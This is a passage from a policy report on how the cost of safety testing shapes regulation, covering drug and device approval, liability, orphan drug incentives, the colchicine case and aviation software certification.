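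Bates and colleagues also consider regulators that can do more than approve or reject, for example by capping a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. To deter bad products, the regulator must ensure that the average profit permitted to a bad product does not exceed the cost of the trial. Given a choice of all the schemes that meet this condition, a company with a good product would pick all-or-nothing approval with a false-pass rate equal to the cost of the trial divided by the maximum profit, which is Tetenov's ratio.

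They then examined simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 1 in 1,600 chance of approval, so submitting one would pay only if approval were worth more than $80 billion. If one strong trial is enough, the chance is 1 in 200 and the threshold falls to $10 billion. The FDA is usually stricter than the most lenient case, a version of accelerated approval that requires only one success in two trials. Under that rule the threshold is only about $1 billion, which an ordinary drug could be worth.

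For a small market, the theory supports a looser test. In the $3 million example, *c*/*b* is 1.5, so no cheat would pay for the test even if every product passed, but neither would an honest developer. The basic theory also assumes that the developer knows its product is bad. The developer in the example doesn't know, so deterring cheats wouldn't prevent its honest mistakes. In case C, a test that passed 15% of unsafe products would still leave an expected harm of $1.5 million.

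Cheap tests have to be much stricter. If a test costs $10,000 and approval is worth $2 million, a bad product must have at most a 0.5% chance of passing. This limit still deters a developer that can retry until it passes, as long as it pays the full price each time, because it would need 200 attempts on average, which would cost the full $2 million. If repeat attempts are free, no pass mark will deter it. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the theory to experiments that a developer adjusts as results come in, and describes a related model in which the regulator pays part of the cost and the developer is unsure whether its product works.

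### When to stop testing

A developer can often run part of a study, look at the results and decide whether to continue. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to make this decision when the same person pays for the research and decides whether to approve the product. That person should continue while the probability that the product is good lies between two limits, approve the product if the probability reaches the upper limit, and give up if it falls to the lower one.

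Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, divide Wald's problem between two parties. The developer pays for the research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator decides, and counts the benefit of a good product and the harm of a bad one, but not the developer's profit or costs. If it had to decide immediately, it would approve when the probability *q* that the product is good is high enough that

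*q* × (gain if good) + (1 − *q*) × (gain if bad) ≥ 0,

where the gain from a bad product is negative. In case C, everyone except the developer gains $5 million from the product and bears the $200 million harm if it is unsafe. The regulator would therefore approve the product once the chance that it was unsafe had fallen from 5% to 2.5%.

A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence will hold out for more than this, since it doesn't pay for the research. But a higher standard makes approval less likely, so the developer gives up sooner when early results are poor. The regulator does better if it commits in advance to a lower standard than it would later demand, because the developer then does more research. Even so, whenever research is costly, the developer abandons some products too early from society's point of view.

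Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, society does best under an arrangement that favors the developer. The developer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it application, and the regulator approves it if the expected benefit at least equals the expected harm. When research is cheap and delay does little harm, the regulator approves too many harmful products under this arrangement. The case for leniency also depends on the developer publishing everything it finds and the regulator judging the harm correctly. It is much weaker if the developer can hide a bad result.

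### The trade-off in coronary stents

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) estimated how much testing was worth its cost for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. The United States and the European Union both required evidence that a stent was safe, but the US also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town collected monthly stent prices and quantities from many US and European hospitals for 2004 to 2013.

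European doctors had more stents to choose from, an average of 39 compared with 11 in the US, and they got the stents that reached both markets ten months earlier. But they had less information. Only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published trial, with an average of 280 patients, compared with 85% and 1,313 patients for FDA-approved stents.

Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers were running American trials. European hospitals' use of these stents became steadier over time and rose on average, but neither happened with stents that were not in American trials. Grennan and Town concluded that European doctors were learning from the trials. They found almost no sign that doctors learned from using the stents, which is unsurprising because nobody was systematically recording which stents led to which outcomes.

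They then built a model to weigh the value of this information against its price. Each additional month of trials delays a stent's arrival and costs its maker $1.6 million. The combined gain to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials lasted 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required, a length statistically indistinguishable from American policy. Longer trials would have increased the EU's total gain from stents by 3.9% if the cost drove less profitable stents off the market, and by 6.3% if it drove none off. Because Europe already benefited from American trials without paying for them, the increase it could achieve in practice was only 1.0% to 2.7%.

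The best additional trial length depends on the cost of testing. If trials cost twice as much and manufacturers drop out when they can't recover the cost, it falls from 16 months to 7. At five times the cost, it falls to zero. Worldwide stent sales exceeded $7.9 billion in 2013. For a product with few users, testing can easily be five times as expensive relative to sales.

Testing also increased demand for stents. In the model, hospitals give stents to 24% of patients examined for narrowed arteries under the EU's requirements, but to only 12.5% without any testing. Evidence can therefore increase a manufacturer's revenue, although Grennan and Town found that additional trials often cost manufacturers more than they gained. Their results concern evidence of effectiveness, because both regulators required safety testing and its value could not be estimated.

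### Liability instead of testing

A government can also let developers decide how much to test and make them pay for any harm they cause. In case A, the developer's expected liability would be $1 million, so it would still sell the product and could compensate the victims out of its profit. In case B, the expected liability would be $10 million, so the developer would withhold the product. Both decisions are correct, and no regulator had to estimate the risk. In case C, however, the developer would also withhold the product instead of testing it, because the test still costs more than the developer can earn, and liability makes it consider the harm to other people but not their benefit.

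Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the developer owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that somebody with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, and *H* is the harm an accident does. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. A developer whose assets *y* are smaller than *H* has reason to minimise roughly *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so it takes too little care, and none if it owns little enough.

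If the developer in case B has $5 million, including its profit from the product, its expected liability is $250,000 instead of $10 million. It can therefore expect to gain $1.75 million by releasing the product untested, although society can expect to lose $8 million. The developer would need $40 million in assets for its expected liability to cancel out the profit. In case C, even a developer that received the entire $7 million benefit would prefer to skip the test unless it had at least $67 million to lose.

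The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a developer pay for harm only if it failed to take proper care. Taking proper care then removes the liability instead of making it less likely, so doing so may be worthwhile even for a developer that could not pay for the full harm.

A developer with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. Shavell's person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to help when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. When insurers can't observe this, cover can make customers less careful. An insurer pricing cover for an untested product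 would need much of the evidence that the developer could not afford to collect.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) examined what happened when the FDA moved established types of medical device into a lower risk class, comparing them with similar devices whose class did not change. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and bringing one through the process costs $75 million on average. Class II devices need a lighter review, which costs $24 million on average, and most Class I devices need only registration.

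Moving devices from Class III to Class II increased patent filings and submissions of new devices by at least 140%, and by more than 300% in some comparisons. The number of newcomers to each device type rose from about one a decade to about seven. Submissions from the firms with the least regulatory experience rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. This is what one would expect if the cost of review had been keeping small firms out.

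The effect on safety is less clear. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries and deaths, but his preferred comparison suggested an increase in hospitalisations. The health economist Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution reviewed an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* and described these results as mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. Only 12 types of device made this move, so the study could easily have missed a real increase in harm.

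When devices moved from Class II to Class I, safety improved. Hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61% to 71%, and the prices of procedures that used them fell by 32%. Rogers attributes the improvement in safety largely to liability. Manufacturers had been able to cite compliance with the Class II rules as a defence in court, and they lost that defence when the rules no longer applied. Large firms, which had the most to lose, improved more than small ones. Among small firms, the share of legal claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply, as Shavell's theory predicts. In 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices, whose manufacturers had no such defence to lose, and the safety of those devices did not improve.

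The FDA chose these devices because it already considered them relatively safe, so the results do not show what would happen if it stopped reviewing new or dangerous ones. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device out of Class III stops making it more dangerous once that type has been on the market for about 30 years, or about 63 years for a move out of Class II. Few AI products have been on the market for nearly that long.

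### Should a product that cannot pay for its testing be sold?

One could argue that a product unable to pay for its own safety testing should not be sold at all. Testing is a cost of doing business, and businesses that cannot cover their costs normally close. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A developer should sell a product only if the benefit is greater than the expected harm.
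2. Without the full test, nobody can tell whether it is.
3. The developer should pay for the test, because it creates the risk.
4. If the product's earnings cannot pay for the test, the product is not worth the cost of testing.
5. A product that cannot pay for its own testing should therefore stay off the market.

Almost everyone would agree that the benefit should exceed the expected harm. Some would add that the people exposed to the harm must consent (see the section on accepting an unmeasured risk). In case A, for example, the developer takes the whole benefit while other people bear the risk, unless the developer is liable and has to compensate them.

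A buyer can sometimes judge the product without the full test. If the harm cannot exceed $20 million, as in case A, releasing the product untested is the best choice at any risk below 10%, and the design and the record of similar products might convince a buyer that the risk is that low. If the harm could reach $200 million, the risk has to be below 1%, so it is much more plausible that nobody can judge the product without the full test.

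Making developers pay for testing seems fair, and it encourages them to design products that are cheap to test. But who should pay is a separate question from whether the product is worth having. Shavell found a similar difficulty with rules that bar people from a risky activity unless they own enough to pay for the harm they might do. Such rules keep out careless people with little to lose, but also people whose activity is worth more than its expected harm. In his model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm.

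The argument fails at step 4, which treats a product's earnings as a measure of its worth. In case C the product earns $2 million but is worth $7 million, more than enough to justify a $3 million test. Until somebody pays for the test, the developer should still keep the product off the market, because releasing it untested would lose $3 million on average. But this is a reason to seek funding for the test rather than abandon the product.

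A defender of the rule could reply that regulators can't tell the cases apart, and that every developer would claim to be in case A. If a regulator allows a mixture of products from both cases to go on sale untested, society gains $1 million from each product like A and loses $8 million on each one like B. A ban is better if more than one product in nine is like B. The rule is therefore a sensible default when nobody has established how much harm a product could do. A developer could earn an exemption by showing that the possible harm is small, which may cost much less than showing that failures are rare.

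## Rare-disease drugs: paying for trials the market will not fund

In case C of the previous section, a product was worth more than the cost of testing it, but its developer earned too little to pay for the test. Drugs for rare diseases are often in this position. A company cannot legally sell a new drug untested, so if it doesn't expect to recoup the cost of the trials, patients go without the drug. The United States has offered companies incentives to test such drugs since 1983, and the European Union since 2000.

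### How a disease becomes an orphan market

A trial for a rare disease enrols fewer patients, but finding and following each one costs more. Jayasundara, Hollis and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs*, compared 100 rare-disease ("orphan") drugs with 100 others, all approved by the FDA between 2000 and 2015. The orphan trials lasted nearly twice as long on average, 1,417 days compared with 774. Eligible patients are scattered, and few doctors know the disease well. The researchers also assumed, based on industry figures, that each patient in the later trials cost 2.5 times as much for an orphan drug. They estimated that the final, Phase III trials cost about $50 million for an orphan drug and $103 million for a non-orphan drug.

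Clinical testing costs less for orphan drugs than for other drugs, but the number of patients can be smaller by a factor of a hundred or more. Counting failed drugs and the cost of capital (the return investors could have earned elsewhere), clinical testing came to $291 million per approved orphan drug and $412 million per approved drug of other kinds. That works out to $58,200 per patient for an orphan drug with 5,000 patients, compared with $412 per patient for another drug with a million. These figures leave out laboratory research and manufacturing.

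The total cost per approved drug is lower for orphan drugs mainly because more of them succeed. Companies spent more on the average orphan drug that entered trials, $55 million compared with $30 million for other drugs, because more orphan drugs reached the expensive late stages. But 33% of them eventually won approval, compared with 10% of the others, so each success had fewer failures to pay for. When Jayasundara and colleagues assumed success rates a fifth lower for orphan drugs, the cost advantage disappeared.

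Estimates of what any drug costs to develop are heavily disputed. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) studied 38 drugs approved in 2019 and found a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. Excluding two of the drugs lowered the mean to $950 million. They note that averages in earlier studies ranged from $539 million to $2.8 billion. The highest figure came from confidential company data that outsiders cannot check.

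Much of the disagreement is about which costs to count. The median drug in Mulcahy and colleagues' sample had direct costs of $150 million. Adding the cost of capital raised this to $193 million, and adding the cost of failed drugs raised it to $708 million. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) reports an increase from $172.7 million to $879.3 million when the same two items are added. Including failures is reasonable when estimating whether a company will invest, since it can't know in advance which drugs will work, but it is misleading when estimating what a particular set of trials cost.

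### What the Orphan Drug Act offers

A company first asks the FDA for orphan designation for its drug, which it can do at any time before approval. The usual test is that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, about 6 in 10,000. Congress added this threshold in 1984. Under the original Act of 1983, the company instead had to have no reasonable expectation of recovering its costs from American sales, which is harder to assess than the number of patients. A drug for a more common disease can still qualify that way, but companies hardly ever try because they would have to show the FDA their forecasts.

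Designation brings a tax credit for clinical testing. The credit originally covered up to 50% of the cost, according to Center Forward (2025), but Congress cut it to 25% starting in 2018. It covers only testing done between designation and approval, according to Strike Tax's *Pharmaceutical Companies Reap Significant Tax Benefits*, and trials abroad count only if the US has too few patients to test. A start-up with no taxable profit has to save the credit for later years or sell itself to a company that can use it.

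In the running example, cutting the credit from 50% to 25% leads the case C developer to drop its product. The developer can expect to earn $1.9 million, before the cost of the test, if it runs the $3 million test. With a 50% credit, it pays $1.5 million for the test and expects to gain $0.4 million. With a 25% credit, it pays $2.25 million and expects to lose $0.35 million.

The FDA also waives its application fee, which has recently exceeded $4 million for a drug with new clinical data, and awards some grants for trials. Like the tax credit, these measures lower the cost of testing. They help even if the drug never sells, although the fee waiver helps only companies that apply for approval.

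After approval, the company gets seven years of exclusivity, probably the incentive that companies value most. During that time the FDA may not approve the same active ingredient from another company for the same use, even if no patent protects it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act* explains that the FDA makes exceptions if the first company can't supply enough of the drug or if a rival's version is clinically superior. A different drug for the same disease can compete at any time.

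A 2021 court decision extended the protection to the whole disease, so a company with approval for adults could have blocked a rival's version for children. Congress reversed this in a law signed on February 3, 2026. According to Spencer Fane's *Congress Enacts Long Awaited Fix to Orphan Drug Exclusivity*, exclusivity now covers only the approved use within the disease, which is how the FDA had always applied it.

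Exclusivity raises the developer's reward, by letting it charge more or keep more of the sales, but leaves the cost of testing unchanged. The developer in case C would need a profit of about $3.16 million to justify the test without any credit, or $2.37 million with the 25% credit. If exclusivity supplies the difference through a higher price, some customers will not buy the product, and its social value will be less than $7 million. The test is still worth paying for as long as that value stays above $3.16 million.

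Orphan drugs are also exempt from some price controls. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, can negotiate the price of a drug only after it has been on the market for seven years, or eleven for a biological product. Starting with the prices for 2028, the waiting period for a former orphan drug begins only when the FDA approves a use outside its orphan designations, according to Jones Day's *Congress Expands Orphan Drug Exemptions from Medicare Price Negotiations* (2025).

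### The European scheme and its reform

The EU's threshold for a rare disease is 5 in 10,000 people, or about 225,000 patients. Its main incentive has been ten years of exclusivity, with a separate ten years for each rare disease that a drug treats. The EU gives no tax credit of its own, but its medicines agency reduces fees and advises companies on trial design. Companies can also apply for EU and national research funds.

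The European Parliament approved a reform of EU pharmaceutical law on November 25, 2026. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the new regulation enters into force on December 23 and that most of it will apply from December 2028. CMS's *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation*, a law firm's summary of the text before its adoption, describes three periods of market exclusivity for orphan drugs. The standard period falls to nine years. A drug for a disease with no authorised treatment gets eleven years if it clearly reduces illness or deaths, and a drug approved based on published literature gets four.

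Each active substance will also get a single period of exclusivity, starting with its first orphan approval. A company that wins approval for another rare disease can extend the period by a year, at most twice. The reform drops the rule under which a drug for a more common disease could qualify because it would not recoup its development costs. That rule was the EU's only direct test for an orphan market in this report's sense.

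| Incentive | United States | European Union | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | 25% of clinical testing costs | None at EU level | Lowers the cost of testing |
| Fees | Application fee waived | Reduced | Lowers the cost |
| Grants | For some trials | EU and national research funds | Lowers the cost |
| Exclusivity | 7 years for each approved use | 10 years for each use; under the reform, usually 9 for each substance | Raises the reward |
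| Delayed price negotiation | Medicare | None at EU level | Raises the reward |
| Priority review voucher | Rare childhood diseases | None for rare diseases | Raises the reward |

### Did the incentives work?

Before the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, the FDA had approved fewer than 40 drugs for rare diseases, by PolicyRisk's count. Since then it has approved more than 650 and granted more than 6,000 orphan designations, according to BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress*. But genetics and biotechnology also advanced greatly over this period, and companies would have developed some of these drugs without the Act. Studies that separate the effect of financial incentives from that of scientific progress provide better evidence of what the Act achieved.

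In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American population to measure how market size affects the number of new drugs. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and the market for young people's drugs shrank. Neither change depended on recent scientific discoveries. They compared these shifts with FDA approvals from 1970 to 2000 and found that a 1% larger market attracted about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

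Later work found a much weaker response. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues used sales data from several countries to estimate that a 1% larger market brings only 0.23% more new drugs. On that estimate, doubling the market would bring about 17% more. Acemoglu and Linn's figure would imply sixteen times as many, which is hard to believe, so it probably shouldn't be applied beyond the gradual changes they studied. Both studies found that companies respond to market size, but their estimates differ so much that the additional revenue needed to bring about one more drug is very uncertain. Dubois and colleagues put it at about $2.5 billion.

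Yin (2008), in *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, studied how the Orphan Drug Act affected clinical trials. He tracked the number of new trials for a large set of rare diseases before and after 1983, and compared it with the trend for diseases too common to qualify. The Act increased new trials by roughly 70%. The increase lasted for the more common of the rare diseases but was temporary for the rarest, perhaps because companies tested the promising compounds they already had and then stopped.

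The running example suggests why the rarest diseases gained so little. A 25% credit changes whether a developer runs the test only for products that would earn between $2.37 million and $3.16 million. A product that would earn $500,000 stays untested, and the developer of one that would earn $10 million collects $750,000 for a test it would have run anyway. Exclusivity also does little for the rarest diseases, because the right to be the only seller is worth little when there are few buyers.

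More trials and more drugs also do not necessarily improve health. Healthcare Economist's *Impact of financial incentives on the value of the marginal drug* (2025) quotes a review by the economist Craig Garthwaite, who accepts that research responds to market incentives but finds the benefit of the extra drugs unclear. Researchers can rarely identify which drugs would not have existed without the incentive.

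### Four criticisms

Critics object most often to the prices. Jayasundara and colleagues cite eculizumab, a drug for a rare blood disease, at up to $500,000 a year for each patient, and imiglucerase, for an inherited disease called Gaucher's, at up to $400,000. Companies reply that they have to recover the whole cost of development from a few patients. That does require a large sum from each patient, such as the $58,200 worked out above, but that was a single payment and these are annual prices. A company with exclusivity charges what insurers will pay, regardless of what the trials cost.

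High prices also result partly from how governments chose to pay for trials. Madl (2019) argues that private incentives let officials avoid some politically toxic questions, such as which diseases deserve limited research money. If the government rewards companies with market exclusivity, insurers and patients pay through higher prices, and no official has to defend the expense in a budget.

A second complaint is that companies divide common diseases into rare subtypes. Mulcahy and colleagues note that companies often develop a drug for several uses in parallel, and that the first approval is often for a narrow use that qualifies for orphan benefits. Yin found in later work that the Act had also increased trials for subdivisions of more common diseases. Some of these subdivisions are medically real. For example, a cancer drug that acts on one mutation may be useless to patients without it.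 The FDA does not accept a subtype if the drug would suit other patients with the disease equally well. The EU's single period of exclusivity is a stronger limit than the FDA's rule, because a company can no longer get a full new period for each additional rare disease. But it also gives companies less reason to test an existing drug for another disease, which may be one of the cheapest ways to find a treatment.

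Some of the money also goes to drugs that companies would have developed anyway. Families USA (2025), a consumer group, says the industry has received significant incentives for decades and still uses rare diseases to argue against lower prices. Orphan drugs have become a substantial business, and Jayasundara and colleagues cite a forecast that they would make up 21.4% of branded prescription sales by 2022. Some waste is unavoidable because the government can't tell which drugs need help and uses the 200,000-patient threshold as a rough proxy. A rule that took back part of the subsidy from very profitable drugs would waste less. The EU had a version of this rule, under which a review after six years could shorten a drug's exclusivity, but the reform abolishes it.

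More than four decades after the Act, fewer than 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment. Center Forward puts the number of rare diseases between 7,000 and 10,000. For many, nobody yet understands the disease well enough to have a drug to test, so subsidizing trials will not help. Others have a candidate drug but only a few dozen patients, and a 25% credit leaves the company to pay three-quarters of the cost. For some of these, regulators accept smaller or weaker trials, which the section on partial assurance discusses.

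### Priority review vouchers

A reward that doesn't depend on the number of patients would do more for the rarest diseases. Priority review vouchers come close to this. When the FDA approves a drug for a rare childhood disease, the company can receive a voucher that shortens the review of another drug application from ten months to about six. The company can use the voucher or sell it, and it is worth the same whether the drug that earned it treats 50 children or 50,000.

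Suppose a company expects its new drug to sell $1 billion a year. If the patent expires on the same date either way, reaching the market four months earlier adds about $330 million in sales. The company might well pay over $100 million for the voucher, which is the going rate according to JD Supra's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. One sold for $350 million in 2015, when few were for sale. Issuing more vouchers lowers their price, so Congress can't extend the scheme to every neglected disease without weakening it.

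The government pays the developer nothing, so the reward never appears in a budget, but FDA reviewers must rush an application that may not be medically urgent. Although the voucher's user pays an extra fee, experienced reviewers are scarce. Patients and insurers also pay for the additional months of protected sales.

The priority review voucher program has had modest results. *Impact of the Priority Review Voucher Program on Drug Development for Rare Pediatric Diseases* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) found no change in how many new drugs for eligible diseases started trials, but drugs already in trials moved from Phase I to Phase II more often. This is consistent with a reward that comes too late to help a small company start trials but makes investors more willing to fund trials already under way.

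Uncertainty about the law has probably weakened the programme's incentive. The programme lapsed on December 20, 2024, after which the FDA could not designate new drugs as eligible. The law of February 2026 revived it until September 30, 2029. A company that starts on a new drug today may need ten years to develop it, so it has to guess whether Congress will renew the programme again.

The FDA commissioner's national priority voucher, a separate program with a similar name, is in more doubt. It rewards products that serve national priorities, and companies cannot sell it. In November, McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency had awarded none since the commissioner left in May. The health department says the pilot is continuing.

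### Colchicine: what one set of trials cost

Doctors have treated gout, a painful inflammation of the joints, with colchicine for more than two centuries. Until 2009, more than twenty American manufacturers sold colchicine tablets for about ten cents each, although the FDA had never formally approved them. This changed after the FDA began an initiative in 2006 to bring old, unapproved drugs up to modern standards (Kesin, 2025, *The three-thousand-year journey of colchicine*). A company that did the studies could earn a period of exclusivity, and URL Pharma, a Philadelphia firm, took up the offer.

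URL Pharma submitted 17 studies, according to *Colcrys Approval Triggers Questions* (Ullman, 2010). Twelve examined interactions with other drugs, and four examined how the body absorbs and clears colchicine. The largest was a trial at 54 centres, in which 184 patients with an attack of gout took the traditional high dose over six hours, a low dose within one hour, or a placebo. The low dose relieved pain about as well as the high one. *Tips from Other Journals* (Moon) reports that 77% of patients on the high dose had diarrhoea, compared with 23% on the low dose.

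The work also produced new safety warnings. Colchicine can be lethal when taken with clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, and the new label warned doctors about this and about interactions with statins. The company also showed that dialysis, which the old labels recommended for an overdose, does not work.

These were useful findings about a drug that can kill, but not all of them were new. European specialists had already recommended the low dose based on expert opinion. The FDA also granted the longest exclusivity for the use with the weakest new evidence. URL Pharma got three years for gout, where it had run a trial, and seven years under the Orphan Drug Act for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. *The Law of Unintended Consequences Rears Its Head* (Cohen, 2010) notes that the application for the fever relied on a literature review. Other researchers had shown in the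 1970s that colchicine prevents attacks of the disease. Under the EU's reform, a drug approved on published evidence would get four years of exclusivity.

The FDA approved the company's version, Colcrys, in 2009 and ordered the other manufacturers to stop selling theirs from October 2010. The price rose to about $5 a tablet. *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years*, by Ly, Giuriato and Song, followed gout patients with employer-sponsored insurance from 2007 to 2019, covering 2.7 million patient-years. The average price of a colchicine prescription rose from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011, and the patient's share rose from $7.37 to $39.49. After adjustment for patients' age, health and insurance, use of the drug fell by 17% in the first year and averaged 27% below its earlier level over the decade.

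Emergency visits for gout rose by 21% in the first year and averaged 40% above their earlier level over the decade. Ly and colleagues had no comparison group of gout patients whose drug stayed cheap, so other changes may explain part of the rise. But visits fell somewhat after competing versions returned in 2015. One apparent benefit was a 32% increase in the use of allopurinol, which prevents attacks, though its use may have been growing anyway.

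The new warnings don't seem to have changed what doctors prescribed. Kesselheim and colleagues found no drop in prescriptions of colchicine together with clarithromycin, according to Medical Xpress (2015). By the previous section's measure, the warning about the deadliest risk was worth little.

The trials cost URL Pharma tens of millions of dollars, according to Kesin. Colcrys brought in about $430 million in 2011 alone, and the Japanese company Takeda bought the firm the next year for $800 million. Patients, their insurers and taxpayers paid for this. Medicaid, the public insurer for Americans with low incomes, paid $0.24 per tablet in 2008 and $4.20 after the approval, and its spending on colchicine rose by 2,833%, according to research by Natalie McCormick and colleagues reported by RheumNow.

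URL Pharma defended its price by citing the safer label, stricter manufacturing and a scheme that offered the drug to poorer patients for as little as $5 a month. One rheumatologist quoted by Ullman suspected that the scheme mainly quietened complaints while insurers kept paying. The government could have bought the same studies for a small fraction of one year's sales and left the other manufacturers in business. Public testing programmes do this for some products, as the section on shared testing describes. The exclusivity was unrelated to the cost of the trials, and gout, with millions of patients, was never an orphan market. The trials went unfunded because, with twenty rivals selling the same tablet, no manufacturer could have recovered the cost of testing it.

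### What carries over to other products

The distinction between lowering the cost of a test and raising the reward for it applies to any product. The firm that makes the rope tool from the first section would get little from a tax credit, because it has almost no profit to tax. A grant paid before the study began would help it far more. A prize or a tradable voucher could work if investors were willing to lend against it, but a voucher for faster review has value only where the wait for a regulator is long enough that firms would pay to shorten it, and most software faces no such wait.

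Exclusivity would be harder still to copy. The FDA can tell whether two tablets contain the same active ingredient and can keep the second off the market. Two rope tools built on different AI models are different products, even if they do the same job, and in most industries nobody needs permission to sell the second. Exclusivity is also less necessary, since a rival can learn little about its own tool from tests of another. And a tool whose underlying model changes twice a year may need new tests long before the reward has paid for the old ones, a problem that doesn't arise with a drug because its molecule stays the same for all seven years of exclusivity.

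The Orphan Drug Act also depends on officials being able to check how many people have a disease. Researchers can estimate this from diagnoses, although companies sometimes argue over where one disease ends and another begins. Nobody can reliably predict how many people will use a piece of software or everything they will use it for, so a developer could describe almost any AI product as a specialist tool for a few hundred customers and then sell it to anyone.

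A drug's harms fall mainly on the people who take it, who also get the benefit. Somebody with a fatal disease may reasonably accept serious side effects, and if only 2,000 people have the disease, at most 2,000 can suffer them. The rope tool, by contrast, could harm many passengers even if few inspectors buy it. Anyone designing a subsidy for products like this would have to consider how much harm each one could do, as well as how few customers it has.

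## Software verification: what proof and certification cost

A software developer can examine a program's code as well as run it, while a drug company can find out whether a molecule is safe only by trying it on living things. Examining the code matters because running the program can't show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, as the section on how much testing a safety claim requires explains. Developers can also follow a prescribed process and test every part of the code, pay an independent body to certify the product, or prove mathematically that the code does what it should.

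### Prescribed process: the aviation standard

Software on airliners normally follows DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, such as tracing every piece of code to a written requirement. The table also gives the failure rates that Rushby associates with the top three levels.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
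|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the plane cannot keep flying and land safely | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 |
| E | None | – | 0 |

Level A adds only two objectives to Level B. One is to check any machine code that the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) added without a matching line in the source. The other is to achieve a stricter kind of test coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level A also requires someone other than the author to check 30 of the objectives, compared with 18 at Level B.

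Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the pilot asks for it and either the left or the right wheels are turning. At Level B, two tests of this rule are enough, one in which it allows reverse thrust and one in which it doesn't. MC/DC requires tests showing that each of the three inputs can change the result by itself, which takes four. A rule with ten inputs needs at least 11 tests, which is still far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. Engineers have to test every decision in the program this way.

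Rushby questions whether the levels justify the failure rates attached to them. In the previous version of the standard, Level B added eight objectives to Level C, and nobody had shown why these should make software a hundred times more reliable. MC/DC supposedly adds another hundredfold improvement, but it measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code's logic, not how often the program fails in service. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, the computer scientist Jackson calls MC/DC extremely costly and notes that studies had yet to confirm its benefits.

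Little good public evidence exists on what each level costs. Most of the figures come from consultants and tool vendors, who sell help with certification. These sellers tend to put the largest cost increase between Levels D and C, which is plausible because the number of objectives more than doubles there.

Manufacturers can limit the cost by dividing the system. Under the aviation guidelines that Rushby describes, a complex Level C program can be part of a Level A system if a much simpler Level A program monitors it for safety violations. Only the monitoring program then has to meet the strictest requirements.

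### Certification by an outside body

Government buyers often want security products to be certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which approved laboratories evaluate products at one of seven levels. The higher levels are expensive. Around 2006 the software vendor Green Hills estimated the full cost of its own high-assurance microkernel, from design to certification, at about $1,000 per line of code, according to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to memory and the processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) gives the same figure as the industry's rule of thumb for the sixth level, and corrects an earlier paper by the same group that misprinted it as $10,000.

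Jackson thinks some of this money is wasted. The Common Criteria concentrate on a product's security functions, although many attacks exploit other parts of it. He says that Microsoft spends "a fortune" on certificates for its operating systems while its own security measures are cheaper and more effective, but he gives no figures. In 2001 an FDA-certified radiotherapy machine in Panama gave patients fatal overdoses, partly because of badly engineered software. Jackson would rather have developers present direct evidence that a particular product has the properties that matter, much like the safety cases described in the first section.

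### Safety equipment that small planes could not have

The cost of certification can also keep safety equipment out of use. An angle-of-attack indicator shows a pilot how close the wing is to stalling, or losing lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. Loss of control, often after a stall, is the leading cause of fatal accidents in small American planes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't require certified equipment in home-built planes, so their builders could fit an inexpensive indicator. Owners of factory-built planes needed an approved device, and few manufacturers could recover the cost of approval from such a small market.

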